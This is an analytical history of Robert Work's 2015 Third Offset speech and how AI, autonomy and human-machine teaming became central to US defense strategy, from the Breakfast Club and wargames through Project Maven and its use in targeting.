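# Robert Work's 2015 Third Offset speech and the turn to AI in US defense

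## The January 2015 speech and the idea of an offset

An offset strategy counters an opponent's advantage, such as larger numbers, with a different strength instead of matching it weapon for weapon. US defense officials use the term for two periods of the Cold War, when the United States made up for the size of the Soviet army first with nuclear weapons and later with guided munitions (missiles, bombs and shells that steer themselves to a target). The Third Offset was an effort to do something similar against China and Russia. Robert Work led it from 2014 to 2017 as deputy secretary of defense.

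Work made the case for a third offset strategy in Washington on 28 January 2015, in a speech whose official transcript is titled *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. Most of the speech is about distance, missiles, money and allies, but it has a reputation as the moment when AI and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction) became central to US defense.

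### Work, Hagel and the launch

Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, where he commanded an artillery battery and then a battalion, and retired as a colonel in 2001, according to the Department of Defense's official biography, *Robert O. Work* (2015). He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank that had helped run wargames for the Pentagon against an imaginary large rival modeled on a rising China, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study from the research organization RAND. From 2009 to 2013 Work was under secretary of the Navy. He spent the following year running another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he and Shawn Brimley published a report subtitled *Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. He returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary in May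 2014.

Work borrowed the word "offset" from Paul Kaminski, who had played a lead part in developing stealth aircraft. Work told the RAND historians that he had watched a talk by Kaminski, posted on YouTube in January 2014, that described how the United States had twice used an "offset strategy" against the Soviet Union. Work saw this as the narrative hook he needed for his own ideas. By August he was publicly calling for a third offset strategy, in a speech to military students that the Pentagon published as *National Defense University Convocation*.

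Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel officially launched the effort on 15 November 2014, when he signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and announced it at a forum in California. Hagel (2014), in *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy*, said he expected the initiative to grow into a third offset strategy. He put Work in charge of the panel that would drive it and ordered a new long-range research program whose fields included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing. Similar proposals were already circulating in Washington. Weeks earlier, at Work's old think tank, Martinage (2014) had argued in *Toward a New Offset Strategy* for using American strengths in unmanned systems and automation to counter other countries' growing missile inventories.

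Nine days after the launch, President Obama announced Hagel's resignation. CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) described the initiative as Work's idea and credited Hagel with giving him cover. In January, then, Work was speaking for an outgoing secretary, while Hagel's successor, Ashton Carter, awaited a confirmation hearing. Work spoke at a forum at the Willard hotel. CNAS's event notice of the same title (2015) lists the hosts as CNAS and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that adapts the alliance to future wars. Michèle Flournoy, who had succeeded Work at CNAS, moderated, and the French general Jean-Paul Paloméros, head of the NATO command, joined the discussion.

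### Why the lost edge mattered

Work began with three shocks of 2014 (Russia's seizure of Crimea, the Islamic State's offensive in Iraq and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa) and said that none of them had changed the Pentagon's basic strategy. He then turned to his main subject, the technological lead that the United States had relied on since the Second World War, which he said was "steadily eroding".

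Work's explanation was that while the United States and its closest allies fought two wars over 13 years, other states studied how American forces operated, looked for weaknesses and built weapons to exploit them. He listed anti-ship and anti-air missiles, long-range strike missiles, electronic warfare, and cyber and counter-space capabilities. Strategists use the term anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, for the combined effect of such systems, which is to keep an enemy out of a region or stop it operating freely there.

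Accurate long-range missiles trouble the United States more than most countries because its forces generally fight overseas, or play "away games", in Work's phrase. They have to cross an ocean and operate close to the opponent, who can use such missiles to attack them along the way. Conventional deterrence, which means discouraging an attack with strong non-nuclear forces, depends on those forces being able to get there. Work argued that if American power projection merely seemed weaker, alliances would come under strain and potential enemies would be harder to deter.

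Work's evidence was mostly about trends. China's defense budget had grown at double-digit rates in nearly every year of the past decade, allied spending had generally fallen, and some competitors were stealing American research through cyber theft and going straight to development. Work conceded that the United States still had a margin but did not say how large it was. He had a reason to stress the danger, because a budget request was due in Congress the following Monday, and he warned more than once about the automatic spending cuts still in law. He said the Pentagon had cut $790 billion from its projected spending over the previous few years. Gentile and colleagues present the erosion of the US margin as the perception of US defense planners and leave open how far intelligence assessments agreed. Work was not alone in this perception. The Pentagon's 2010 strategy review had already called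 for answers to Chinese A2/AD weapons, and one of his aides recalled that by about 2014 the regional commands, especially the Pacific command, were suggesting that they lacked basic tools for fighting China.

### The two earlier offsets, as Work told them

Work began his history in 1953, when President Eisenhower took office facing 175 Soviet divisions. Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its NATO allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking them. Air Force Magazine (2016) traces the Soviet figure to CIA estimates of the time. Western Europe was still rebuilding and Eisenhower wanted a balanced budget, so they could not raise a force that large. His "New Look" policy cut military manpower and relied for deterrence on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. The Soviet Union then built up its own nuclear forces, and by the 1970s, in Work's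 account, the risk of escalation had become too great for the nuclear threat to be credible.

Soviet doctrine called for attacking in echelons, successive waves of armored forces stretching far behind the front, so NATO might stop the first wave and still lose to the ones behind it. In the summer of 1973, the agency now called DARPA, which funds advanced military research, started the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program to find a non-nuclear answer. The program recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss". A missile that nearly always hits can do with ordinary explosives what had previously taken a small nuclear warhead.

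From 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, turned this into a strategy. They had DARPA combine the pieces in a project called Assault Breaker, in which airborne sensors would find the rear echelons and ballistic missiles would scatter anti-armor submunitions over them. A test at White Sands, New Mexico, succeeded in 1982. Work said that Soviet planners were watching, and that by 1984 the chief of their General Staff was describing precise conventional weapons as equal in destructive effect to tactical nuclear ones. The 1991 Gulf War gave public proof of the strategy when an early American battle network defeated Iraqi heavy formations organized on the Soviet model. A battle network links sensors, command systems and weapons so that one part can strike what another detects.

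Work used this history to argue that well-chosen technology can cancel an enemy's advantage for decades. The RAND historians doubt that it shows so much. They call the labels "ahistorical" because nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a First Offset. Brown and a few others did describe their policy as an offset, but it was mainly advocates of the Third Offset who later presented the two episodes as a series. A more serious problem is that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can say whether either offset would have stopped it. That does not mean the offsets failed, since successful deterrence would also have meant no invasion. Work's story about the Soviet General Staff is some evidence that the second offset impressed Soviet military leaders, but it leaves open whether Moscow would otherwise have attacked.

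The Gulf War is a weak substitute for a test against the opponent the Pentagon designed the weapons to fight, because Iraq was far weaker. Gentile and colleagues point to research that gives much of the credit for the victory to the Iraqi army's structural weakness and to the coalition's unity, leadership and logistics.

The First Offset looks even weaker as a model. Critics inside the US government were attacking the New Look by the end of the 1950s, and President Kennedy replaced it with a policy of "flexible response" soon after taking office in 1961. Work himself was inconsistent about how long it had lasted. He told the students in August 2014 that the first offset "wasn't enduring", but told the forum in January 2015 that it had endured for decades. In his prepared text, summarized in the Pentagon news report *Offset Strategy Puts Advantage in Hands of U.S., Allies* (Roulo, 2015), he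 took a middle position and called the second offset far more enduring than the first.

RAND's historians think the accuracy of the story doesn't matter, because Work was using it to persuade a large bureaucracy and it served that purpose well. That seems a fair judgment of his leadership, but it offers less reassurance that a third offset would work, especially since the parallel is loose in another way. Brown and Perry were offsetting superior numbers, while Work was trying to offset the spread of the weapons they had pioneered.

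### What would be different this time

Work acknowledged that the Cold War pattern would not simply repeat, and he named three differences.

Work did not expect the advantage to last. In the 1950s and the 1970s, American planners knew their adversary and could choose a field in which they expected to stay ahead, but Work no longer thought that possible. He instead proposed a rolling effort in which promising technologies would enter service within about five years, longer-range advances would arrive in the 2020s, and research begun immediately might produce results in the 2030s. He was blunter in April, predicting in the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference* that battlefield advantages would be "very short-lived".

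Work kept correcting himself from "strategy" to "strategies" because North Korea and Iran, Russia and China, and armed groups with advanced weapons would each probably call for a separate approach. The main task in the Pacific was to overcome A2/AD networks, while in Europe it included countering the ambiguous, half-hidden warfare that Russia had used in Crimea.

The important technologies now came from commercial companies, whereas military laboratories had produced the key advances of the earlier offsets. In the 1970s, people from industry had led the research program's panels. Work said the Pentagon could no longer allow this because it would give their companies an unfair advantage, and he admitted that his department was still working out how to reach the commercial sector.

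This last point largely explains why the advantage would not last, since China can also get technology that is on the open market. Work answered with an analogy to the years between the world wars, when many countries were developing radio, radar, aircraft and mechanized vehicles at once, and the edge went to whoever combined them in a new way of fighting. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the advantage depend on organization rather than invention, and it makes the strategy hard to define. Flournoy raised this problem in her opening question. She recalled an earlier Pentagon slogan, "transformation", which had come to mean all things to all people, and asked what problem the offset was supposed to solve. Work's reply was so inclusive that it is difficult to say what would not count as an offset strategy. He described a broad, continual review of capabilities, and said that even the effort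 to fight in the Middle East without large ground forces was an offset strategy.

### What Work asked of the allies

NATO had taken part in the Second Offset. The European-American Workshop began meeting in 1975 to work out how the alliance could use the new weapons, and NATO later adopted its own version of the plan to strike the enemy's rear echelons. Work wanted NATO to take part in the Third Offset too, and he was specific about three things.

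Work asked the allies to specialize. He said that each was good at something and that the alliance could not afford much duplication at its current low level of spending, so members should establish who led in areas such as undersea technology, mine warfare, or advanced missiles. The prepared text referred to "niche roles" for some allies. He expected more joint demonstrations, modeled on the large Cold War exercises, in which allies could try out new concepts and technologies together. He also pressed them to honor their pledge at NATO's September 2014 summit in Wales to move toward spending 2 percent of national output on defense. He argued that fear of a technology gap within NATO was closely related to a growing gap in resources.

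Flournoy put the American interest well when she worried about the United States standing "all alone with beautiful technologies", with no allies able to fight alongside it. Paloméros called the risk of a two-tier alliance a permanent concern. Neither pressed Work on the obvious problem with specialization: if an alliance leaves mine warfare to one member, it depends on that member taking part in the fight.

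### What the transcript contains on AI

The terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" do not appear in the transcript of Work's address or the discussion after it, and neither does any mention of people and machines working as a team. Robotics and "autonomous operating guidance and control systems" come up once, in a list of technologies that Work said the commercial sector was driving. The others were visualization, biotechnology, miniaturization, advanced computing and big data, and 3D printing. Unmanned undersea vehicles also appear once, among the technologies in the new budget, alongside sea mines, high-speed strike weapons, electromagnetic rail guns and lasers. Work told the audience that there were no "silver bullet solutions", and repeated afterwards that the effort was not all about technology.

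The transcript is incomplete, but it is unlikely to be missing a passage on AI. The transcriber marked five inaudible passages in Work's address and four in his answers, with many more in Paloméros's remarks. None of the gaps in Work's remarks falls in either list of technologies. The missing words include the name of the Soviet marshal and part of a sentence about Ebola. Reporting from the time supports this reading. Roulo, who worked from the prepared text, did not mention AI, and the student news service Medill on the Hill highlighted unmanned sea vehicles, high-speed strike weapons and advanced aeronautics.

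Work had co-written a report on robotic warfare a year before the speech, so he was already interested in the subject. Gentile and colleagues found that the leaders of the Third Offset contradicted one another about technology. They found that Work sometimes named AI and autonomous vehicles as the strategy's core, and at other times did not mind which technologies it used, so long as they came with new ways of fighting. In January 2015 he took the second view. By April, The Washington Times (2015) reported, he was telling the Army War College that the strategy would rely heavily on autonomous systems. In speeches later that year, he put AI and human-machine teaming at its center.

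## How AI and human-machine teaming became the core of the strategy

On 10 September 2015, Work told the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, that the strategy would be "based on increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", as Defense News reported. He used human-machine collaboration to mean machines helping people make better and faster decisions, and combat teaming to mean people and unmanned systems carrying out operations together. He called the pair "the big idea" at a forum in California on 7 November, according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. On 14 December, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he said at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that AI and autonomy would drive the third offset, as miniature nuclear warheads had driven the first and microprocessors the second.

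The emphasis shifted between these speeches. In London, Work still emphasized rail guns, directed-energy weapons and fast projectiles fired from ordinary guns as cheaper ways to stop missile salvos. By December he had grouped the strategy's technology under five headings, none of them for guns or lasers.

### What changed during 2015

The long-range research program Hagel had ordered did not start as an AI program. When the Pentagon asked companies for ideas in December 2014, its request listed space, undersea, air dominance and strike, air and missile defense, and "other technology-driven concepts", according to Defense Industry Daily. By September 2015, the program had reached a conclusion that gave machines a larger role. Work told the London audience that large units were too vulnerable to guided munitions and would have to split into smaller ones that could still fight together. He expected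 teaming with machines to make these scattered forces more agile and lethal.

A summer study on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that gives the defense secretary independent advice, had more to do with the turn to AI. Gentile and colleagues write that it convinced Work that autonomy would be one of the key components of any offset, and perhaps the key one. Greg Grant, who was Work's special assistant, similarly said in Manea's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025) that the study gave the strategy a "central hypothesis" that the more AI and autonomy the Pentagon could put into a battle network, the greater its potential advantage.

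The case for AI and autonomy was a hypothesis. Work told the California forum that every member of the study had said "we can't prove it", but that they believed AI and autonomy were at an inflection point. He repeated the caveat in December. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) finished gathering information in August 2015, but the Pentagon did not clear it for publication until the following June, so outsiders could not yet check the reasoning. The published text, excerpted in *Defense Science Board report on Autonomous Systems* (2016), likewise concluded that, "while difficult to quantify", autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value.

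Work also cited a bank's forecast that smart machines and robots would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent, and a prediction by Russia's chief of the General Staff that a fully robotic unit might soon conduct operations independently. Both were forecasts, and factories are much more orderly than battlefields. The board was right that AI was about to improve quickly, but it had less reason to think that the improvement would favor the United States, since the board had itself reported that autonomous capabilities were readily available to adversaries.

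At the California forum, Work also claimed support from three efforts inside the Pentagon. The Strategic Capabilities Office sought new uses for weapons already in service, a set of portfolio reviews was meant to identify investments that could pay off within about ten years, and the long-range research program focused further ahead. Work said the three reached "exactly the same" conclusions about 70 to 75 percent of the time.

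This figure is weaker than it sounds because Work did not explain how anyone had counted the agreements. The Defense Science Board study was not one of the three efforts, so the figure does not measure support for the board's view of AI. All three efforts also served the same leaders and addressed the same problem, and their conclusions may have matched because they started from the same assumptions. Because the research program's activities are classified, Gentile and colleagues say little about them.

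### The five building blocks

Work presented all five headings in California a month before his video address to the London institute on 8 December. Sherman (2015), in *DOD unveils technology areas that will drive 'Third Offset' investments, experimentation*, reported them as new at the time of the London address. Work gave his fullest set of examples at CNAS on 14 December.

**Learning machines** were for tasks too large or too fast for people. Work said that Coherence Out of Chaos, a program at the government's mapping agency, would make sense of the flood of satellite data and direct analysts to what deserved a closer look. AI specialists had told him that learning machines could also warn of operations like Russia's in Crimea, where soldiers wore no insignia. His examples of tasks too fast for people were cyber defense and jamming. When the crew of an American electronic-warfare aircraft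 met an unfamiliar signal, they used to report it after landing, and specialists would reproduce it and might eventually find a response. Work expected two DARPA programs, ARC and BLADE, to produce machines that could work out the response during the flight.

He also cited Iron Dome, the Israeli system that calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Predicting where a rocket will land does not require machine learning, so Iron Dome is better evidence that armed forces already trusted automation than of what newer AI could do.

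**Human-machine collaboration** meant using machines to improve a person's decisions. Work's favorite example was the F-35, which he described as a flying sensor computer rather than a fighter plane. It gathers information from all around the aircraft, analyzes it and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet. Critics complained that older fighters could turn more tightly or fly faster, but Work thought speed and agility mattered less than what the pilot could understand.

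**Assisted human operations** were the military equivalent of a car's lane-departure alarm. Work imagined infantry with wearable electronics, "combat apps" and perhaps exoskeletons, and mentioned a DARPA program to automate enough of a cockpit to reduce the crew. He distinguished this from "enhanced" human operations, which he said adversaries were pursuing. He said this frightened him, and that the United States had yet to decide whether it was comfortable doing the same.

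**Human-machine combat teaming** was already under way. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together, and the Navy was pairing its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Paul Scharre, who ran the future-warfare program that Work had founded at CNAS, said in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* that the armed forces had at first thought of drones as machines to send alone on dull or dangerous missions. Now the drone was becoming an extension of the helicopter's sensors. Some unmanned systems then needed several operators each, but Work wanted a single commander to direct a whole swarm. An Army intelligence official quoted in the same article questioned how a pilot could manage numerous autonomous systems while also flying a helicopter.

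**Network-enabled weapons** were to keep working under cyber attack and jamming. Work's example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which the Pentagon was modifying to find its target without GPS. He introduced this category at CNAS as "semi-autonomous weapons", then called it "autonomous weapons" when he listed the five again a few minutes later. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets itself. A bomb that steers without GPS toward a target chosen by a person is therefore semi-autonomous. It is unclear from Work's remarks whether he was being careless or had more independent weapons in mind as well.

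### Seven missiles

Work used a naval example to show how the five would operate together. In it, the United States fires seven missiles at a group of enemy warships. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. It detects something not in its library of known defenses and reports it over the network. A learning machine analyzes the report and recommends a response. The mission commander adjusts the plan for the next salvo and orders a change to the missiles' software to make the next seven more effective. In a later book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work called the kind of fighting he expected "algorithmic warfare" and presented it as the next step in the evolution of battle networks.

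People make two decisions in this sequence. They launch the first salvo, and the commander changes the second. Work did not say who would choose the ship that each missile hits, or how long the commander would have to consider the machine's advice. The commander would probably know about the new defense only from the missile's report and the machine's analysis of it, so if the next salvo had to leave within minutes, approval could easily become a formality.

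The chain could break in several places. The missile might misread what it detects, or the enemy might stage a false defense to provoke a harmful change. Jamming might block the report. The learning machine might infer too much from a single observation. The software update is perhaps the most serious weakness, because an intruder might be able to use the same channel that lets a commander alter seven missiles at once, and even an honest mistake would affect the whole salvo.

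In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Sadler (2016), a serving Navy captain, supported the strategy but warned of cyber intrusion, brittle programming and attacks on the communications that human control depends on. The Defense Science Board wanted people or machines to be able to tell whether a deployed system was working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it was not. However, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the board did not examine catastrophic failures in any depth. Work admitted that many people in his own department doubted that anyone could perfect and protect such a network. He answered that careful design and "learning defenses" made it possible, and that it was in any case a requirement, which is a reason to try but not evidence that the network would work.

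Later experience in Ukraine suggests that the doubters were right about the weakness. Grant, who has spent time with Ukrainian front-line units, told Manea that they had lost thousands of drones to jamming. In response, their pilots tap a target on a screen, and software on the drone locks on and completes the attack without the radio link. Sadler predicted something like this in 2016, writing that protecting communications and keeping up with a fast opponent would push designers toward more autonomy. When a network is under attack, people therefore tend to lose the later chances to intervene, including the one that Work's missile example depends on.

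### Work's limit on lethal force

Work knew that talk of AI weapons alarmed people, and in London he raised the fear of "killer robots" himself. At CNAS he said humans "should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force", but immediately made an exception for when the United States was under attack at "machine speeds". He wanted a machine that could defend it then. He had told the California forum about missiles arriving at Mach 6, and Sherman reported that on 8 December he said there would be times when you must "turn over your fate to the learning machine".

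In Work's examples, the exception for defense hardly conflicts with the limit on machines killing, since shooting down a missile or blocking a cyber attack usually kills nobody. The exception is harder to keep narrow when the incoming threat is a crewed aircraft. The argument from speed also applies beyond defense. If an enemy can find and strike a target within seconds, a commander who waits for human approval before striking back may lose. An observer in The Cipher Brief, quoted in OODA Loop's *Future Warfare Will Not Allow Meaningful Human Control* (2017), thought the Third Offset led to this, and described it as "the decline of the human in the business of operating weapons systems". That contradicts what Work said he wanted, but it follows fairly directly from his reasoning about speed.

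An example Work gave reporters after the California forum shows how broadly the word "decide" can be interpreted. He imagined a fighter pilot giving standing orders to four unmanned wingmen, Breaking Defense reported. One order might be to scan a sector and launch if an aircraft there did not return the signal that identifies it as friendly. The pilot decides in advance to attack a category of aircraft, and the machine determines that a particular aircraft belongs to that category and fires. Work's limit permits this if a general order counts as a decision to use lethal force and forbids it if a person must judge each attack, but he did not say which he meant.

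### The chess analogy

Work's favorite evidence for keeping people involved came from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Work thought a 2005 tournament was more important. It was a "freestyle" tournament, in which people may consult computers as they play. Two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and machines and won $20,000. Chess players call the combination of a person and a machine a centaur, and Breaking Defense applied the name to Work's whole strategy. In London, Work said, without giving a source, that a human and a machine together would beat either humans or machines alone 70 percent of the time.

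The example was already ten years old, and chess programs had improved enormously since. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, comparing the best human with the best program stopped making sense after 2005, the year the amateurs won. A human might still add something to a program, and the best place to look for this is correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move. ChessBase argues that people still contribute there, especially by researching opening moves with the machine.

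Human players may still add something to chess programs, but recent results hardly show it. In the world correspondence championship final that began in 2022, at least 126 games ended in draws and none produced a winner. These draws are weak evidence, because both sides had the same kind of help. A better test would match a centaur, a human working with a program, against the same program running alone on equal hardware. Still, any advantage the human retains seems small and seems to depend on days of analysis. Work wanted machines to help people make better decisions faster, so even a favorable reading of modern chess offers little support for his argument.

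Work's better argument did not depend on chess. He said in California that automated systems rely on old data, whereas a thinking enemy changes strategy all the time. War also has no fixed rules, and each side hides its forces, so human judgment could remain valuable there long after it has stopped mattering in chess. But chess does show that human help can matter in one decade and hardly at all in the next, so the right division of labor between commander and machine in 2015 may not be the right one now.

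### The charge of faith in technology

Shawn Brimley, Work's co-author on the report on robotic warfare, put the main objection to him at CNAS in December. Skeptics in and around the Pentagon thought that advocates of new technology misunderstood the human nature of war and neglected matters such as training, personnel and the location of forces. Gentile and colleagues report a similar complaint from scholars, who saw the Third Offset as a belief that AI and a few other technologies would be a silver bullet.

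Work found the charge frustrating. The strategy's whole purpose, he said, was to make people more effective in combat, and technology could not be separated from how a force organized itself to use it. He went back to his analogy with the interwar years, this time citing the German army's blitzkrieg. Breaking Defense pointed out that France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, with better armor, but had not thought of using them for rapid maneuver and so had not put radios in them.

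By that standard, though, the Third Offset was still incomplete in December 2015. Six days earlier, Work had said he was confident in the technologies but "not confident at all" about the organizations and ways of fighting that would use them. He called this a period of discovery and planned wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test the hypothesis about the five building blocks. He was also counting on the initiative of American troops. When a reporter asked whether rivals could copy that initiative too, he claimed only a marked advantage at the start.

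When Manea interviewed Grant ten years later, Grant agreed that the strategy was mainly about technology, which Work had denied, and asked what else the United States could rely on. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would be far from home and outnumbered. Without better weapons, their only advantage would be fighting spirit, which Grant called "a shaky one to stake your strategy on". This is a strong argument that the United States needs some technological edge, but it does not show that AI can provide one, particularly against an opponent with access to the same commercial technology.

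Grant believes that the war in Ukraine has largely confirmed what Work foresaw about autonomy. Some units there now send ground robots instead of soldiers to deliver supplies, which supports Work's belief that unmanned systems would take over dangerous jobs. The war offers less support for the idea of a lasting American edge, because Grant also describes Russian drone units that are very good and growing.

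Even after these speeches, the Third Offset's leaders did not all agree that it was about AI. Raj Shah, who took over the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office in 2016, disagreed most strongly. He told the RAND historians that no single technology, or even several, could amount to a new offset, and that how quickly the department could adopt commercial inventions mattered more.

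## What the Pentagon did with the idea

Work had the defense secretary's backing, but many people in the Pentagon did not want a third offset. They had heard similar promises about new technology since the 1990s, and the armed services feared they would have to give up brigades, squadrons and ships to pay for it. Kathryn Harris, who was Hagel's special assistant, told Gentile and colleagues that many leaders "figured they could just wait this out". That was a sensible plan, since no deputy secretary of that decade stayed much longer than three years.

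### The panel and the Breakfast Club

Work's main tool was the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which Hagel had announced in November 2014. Work led it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence. Every three months, 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies met to discuss how to regain an edge over China and Russia.

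Many of the members were skeptical at first. In March 2015 the vice chairman, Admiral James Winnefeld, told them that anyone who meant to stall was making a mistake. Christine Wormuth, then the Pentagon's policy chief, compared the early meetings to being told to eat her vegetables, but said she came to see that they were important. The services resisted longest. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's budget, told the RAND historians that the Navy accepted Work's argument but still had to run the fleet it had, and could not free much money without giving up some of its missions.

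The Breakfast Club sat below the panel and was made up of colonels and civilians of similar rank who had direct access to their bosses. They met every other Wednesday at 8:30 a.m. next to Work's office, reportedly without breakfast or coffee. Work would put his head around the door and ask, "What have you come up with to screw China today?" Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, estimated that at first a third of the members believed in the Third Offset, a third had been ordered to attend, and a third were curious skeptics. They drafted the panel's papers and checked Work's speeches, including the one in London. Greg Grant told Manea that they also searched the Pentagon for good ideas that had no senior sponsor.

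Grant recalled that Work's office also pushed less directly, by slipping a line into a speech Hagel was to give to the Army. The line reminded soldiers that their service had once run the country's coastal artillery, which Grant said gave cover to officers who wanted the Army to sink ships from land.

### Wargames

In February 2015 Work complained in a memo that wargaming at the Pentagon had "atrophied". He later withdrew the complaint. As he told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, the services were running plenty of games, "but the leaders had no idea". Nobody shared the results. So Work and General Paul Selva, who had succeeded Winnefeld, moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund. Anyone who wanted a grant from it had to post their findings in a classified archive, which held the results of more than 250 games by the time of the interview.

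According to Grant, Work hoped that officers who played these games would discover for themselves why they needed new weapons. The size of the archive shows that the services took the money, but it doesn't show whether the games changed what the services bought.

Work's focus on weapons also displaced other projects. Elaine Simmons, deputy director of the Pentagon's office for cost and program analysis, recalled that her office had wanted to commission a study of suicide among service members. Work said no because he wanted it to concentrate on new capabilities.

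### Old weapons and new suppliers

Ashton Carter was mainly responsible for creating two offices with strong ties to the Third Offset. As deputy secretary in 2012, he created the Strategic Capabilities Office, which adapted existing weapons. Its best-known success was modifying the SM-6, a missile for shooting down aircraft, so that it could also hit ships. The office also worked on the Perdix, a drone small enough to fit in a hand, which MIT students had designed with a 3D-printed body and the electronics of a commercial cellphone. In Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), Work imagined an aircraft dropping 30 of them into enemy air defenses, where they would form a network.

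The Third Offset increased this office's funding, though by how much is unclear. Work said its projects had grown from under $200 million a year to more than $1 billion. Gentile and colleagues cite a budget increase from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Work was describing projects spread across the services, so he may have counted money outside the office's own budget.

Carter proposed the other office, Defense Innovation Unit Experimental or DIUx, as secretary in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015. Its job was to bring the Pentagon technology from companies that did not normally sell to it. The CIA already had a venture capital firm, In-Q-Tel, for this purpose, but some start-ups disliked giving up a share of the company. DIUx offered contracts instead and aimed to sign them within about 60 days. It also asked a military customer to provide part of the money to prove that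 the need was real.

One DIUx project was for the Navy SEALs, who were losing the first person through the door on raids. They wanted better body armor, but DIUx sent them to five engineers from MIT, who built a small drone that could fly into a room, map it and show where people were. The contract cost $1.5 million. The RAND historians call this a good innovation but point out that none of the DIUx programs came close to the shift that the word "offset" implies. Still, the Pentagon made DIUx permanent in 2018 and dropped "Experimental" from its name.

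### The $12 to 15 billion

In December 2015 Work told his CNAS audience that the 2017 budget would probably include $12 billion to $15 billion for Third Offset wargames, experiments and demonstrations, not $30 billion. He did not say how many years the money would cover, but Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue 'Enhanced Human Ops?' DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) reported it as money for fiscal 2017 alone.

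The Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over five years, according to Inside Defense, with more than $6 billion of the capabilities classified. Work's forecast was three to four times too high if he meant a single year, and somewhat low if he meant five years. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, treated the same range as a five-year total in Federal News Radio's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*. That makes the longer period more likely, although she may only have been interpreting Work's figure.

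Blakeley counted only the few categories she thought the strategy was about, and found about $1 billion in a defense budget of more than $600 billion. A broader count could be much higher, since Work said the F-35 and the Air Force's new bomber fitted the strategy, though both programs predated it. All these figures cover what the Pentagon requested or planned, not what it spent. The Congressional Research Service (2017) found that Congress generally supported the strategy. It put Carter's whole research and development request for 2017 at $72 billion, up 2.8 percent from the year before, which was a modest rise for a department trying to recover a technological lead.

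The request also favored quick results. Work told Breaking Defense in February 2016 that he needed "another year of really thinking" before making firm bets, and that the demonstrations were meant to give the next administration options. Basic research was not central to the strategy, as AIP's *Tensions Arise between DOD and Congress over Future of Defense Innovation* noted, and the Pentagon did not stress it in hearings or budget requests. Yet Work had said in January 2015 that research begun at once might pay off in the 2030s.

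### Project Maven

Grant told Manea that people struggled to picture what AI could do for them, and that most of the Pentagon's AI work consisted of "hobby projects". Work wanted something that troops in the field could use. The panel was already supervising two demonstration projects, and Maven became the third. One of the earlier two used AI to search satellite images for North Korean missiles, and the other was a joint center for space operations.

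Work set up Project Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017, under the name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Its first task was to process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, because the drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. People marked objects such as vehicles and buildings in old footage, and engineers used these examples to train software to label similar objects in new footage. An analyst could then go straight to the moments that mattered. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, said in July 2017 that it was starting with 38 classes of object. The analysts were supporting a bombing campaign, though the software did not choose what to attack.

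Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in "the business of war", and in June Google decided not to renew the contract. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Gentile and colleagues call Google's withdrawal a blow. The withdrawal exposed a weakness in Work's reliance on commercial technology, because a company's staff can refuse to supply it. Maven continued with other contractors, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir.

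Maven also grew well beyond video. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one map, suggests possible targets and helps staff send them to units that can strike. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Work signed the memo that founded the project but left the Pentagon less than three months later, and others turned Maven into a targeting system.

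### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how carefully anyone checked each target, because many teams would have been working at once and planners may have picked some targets long before.

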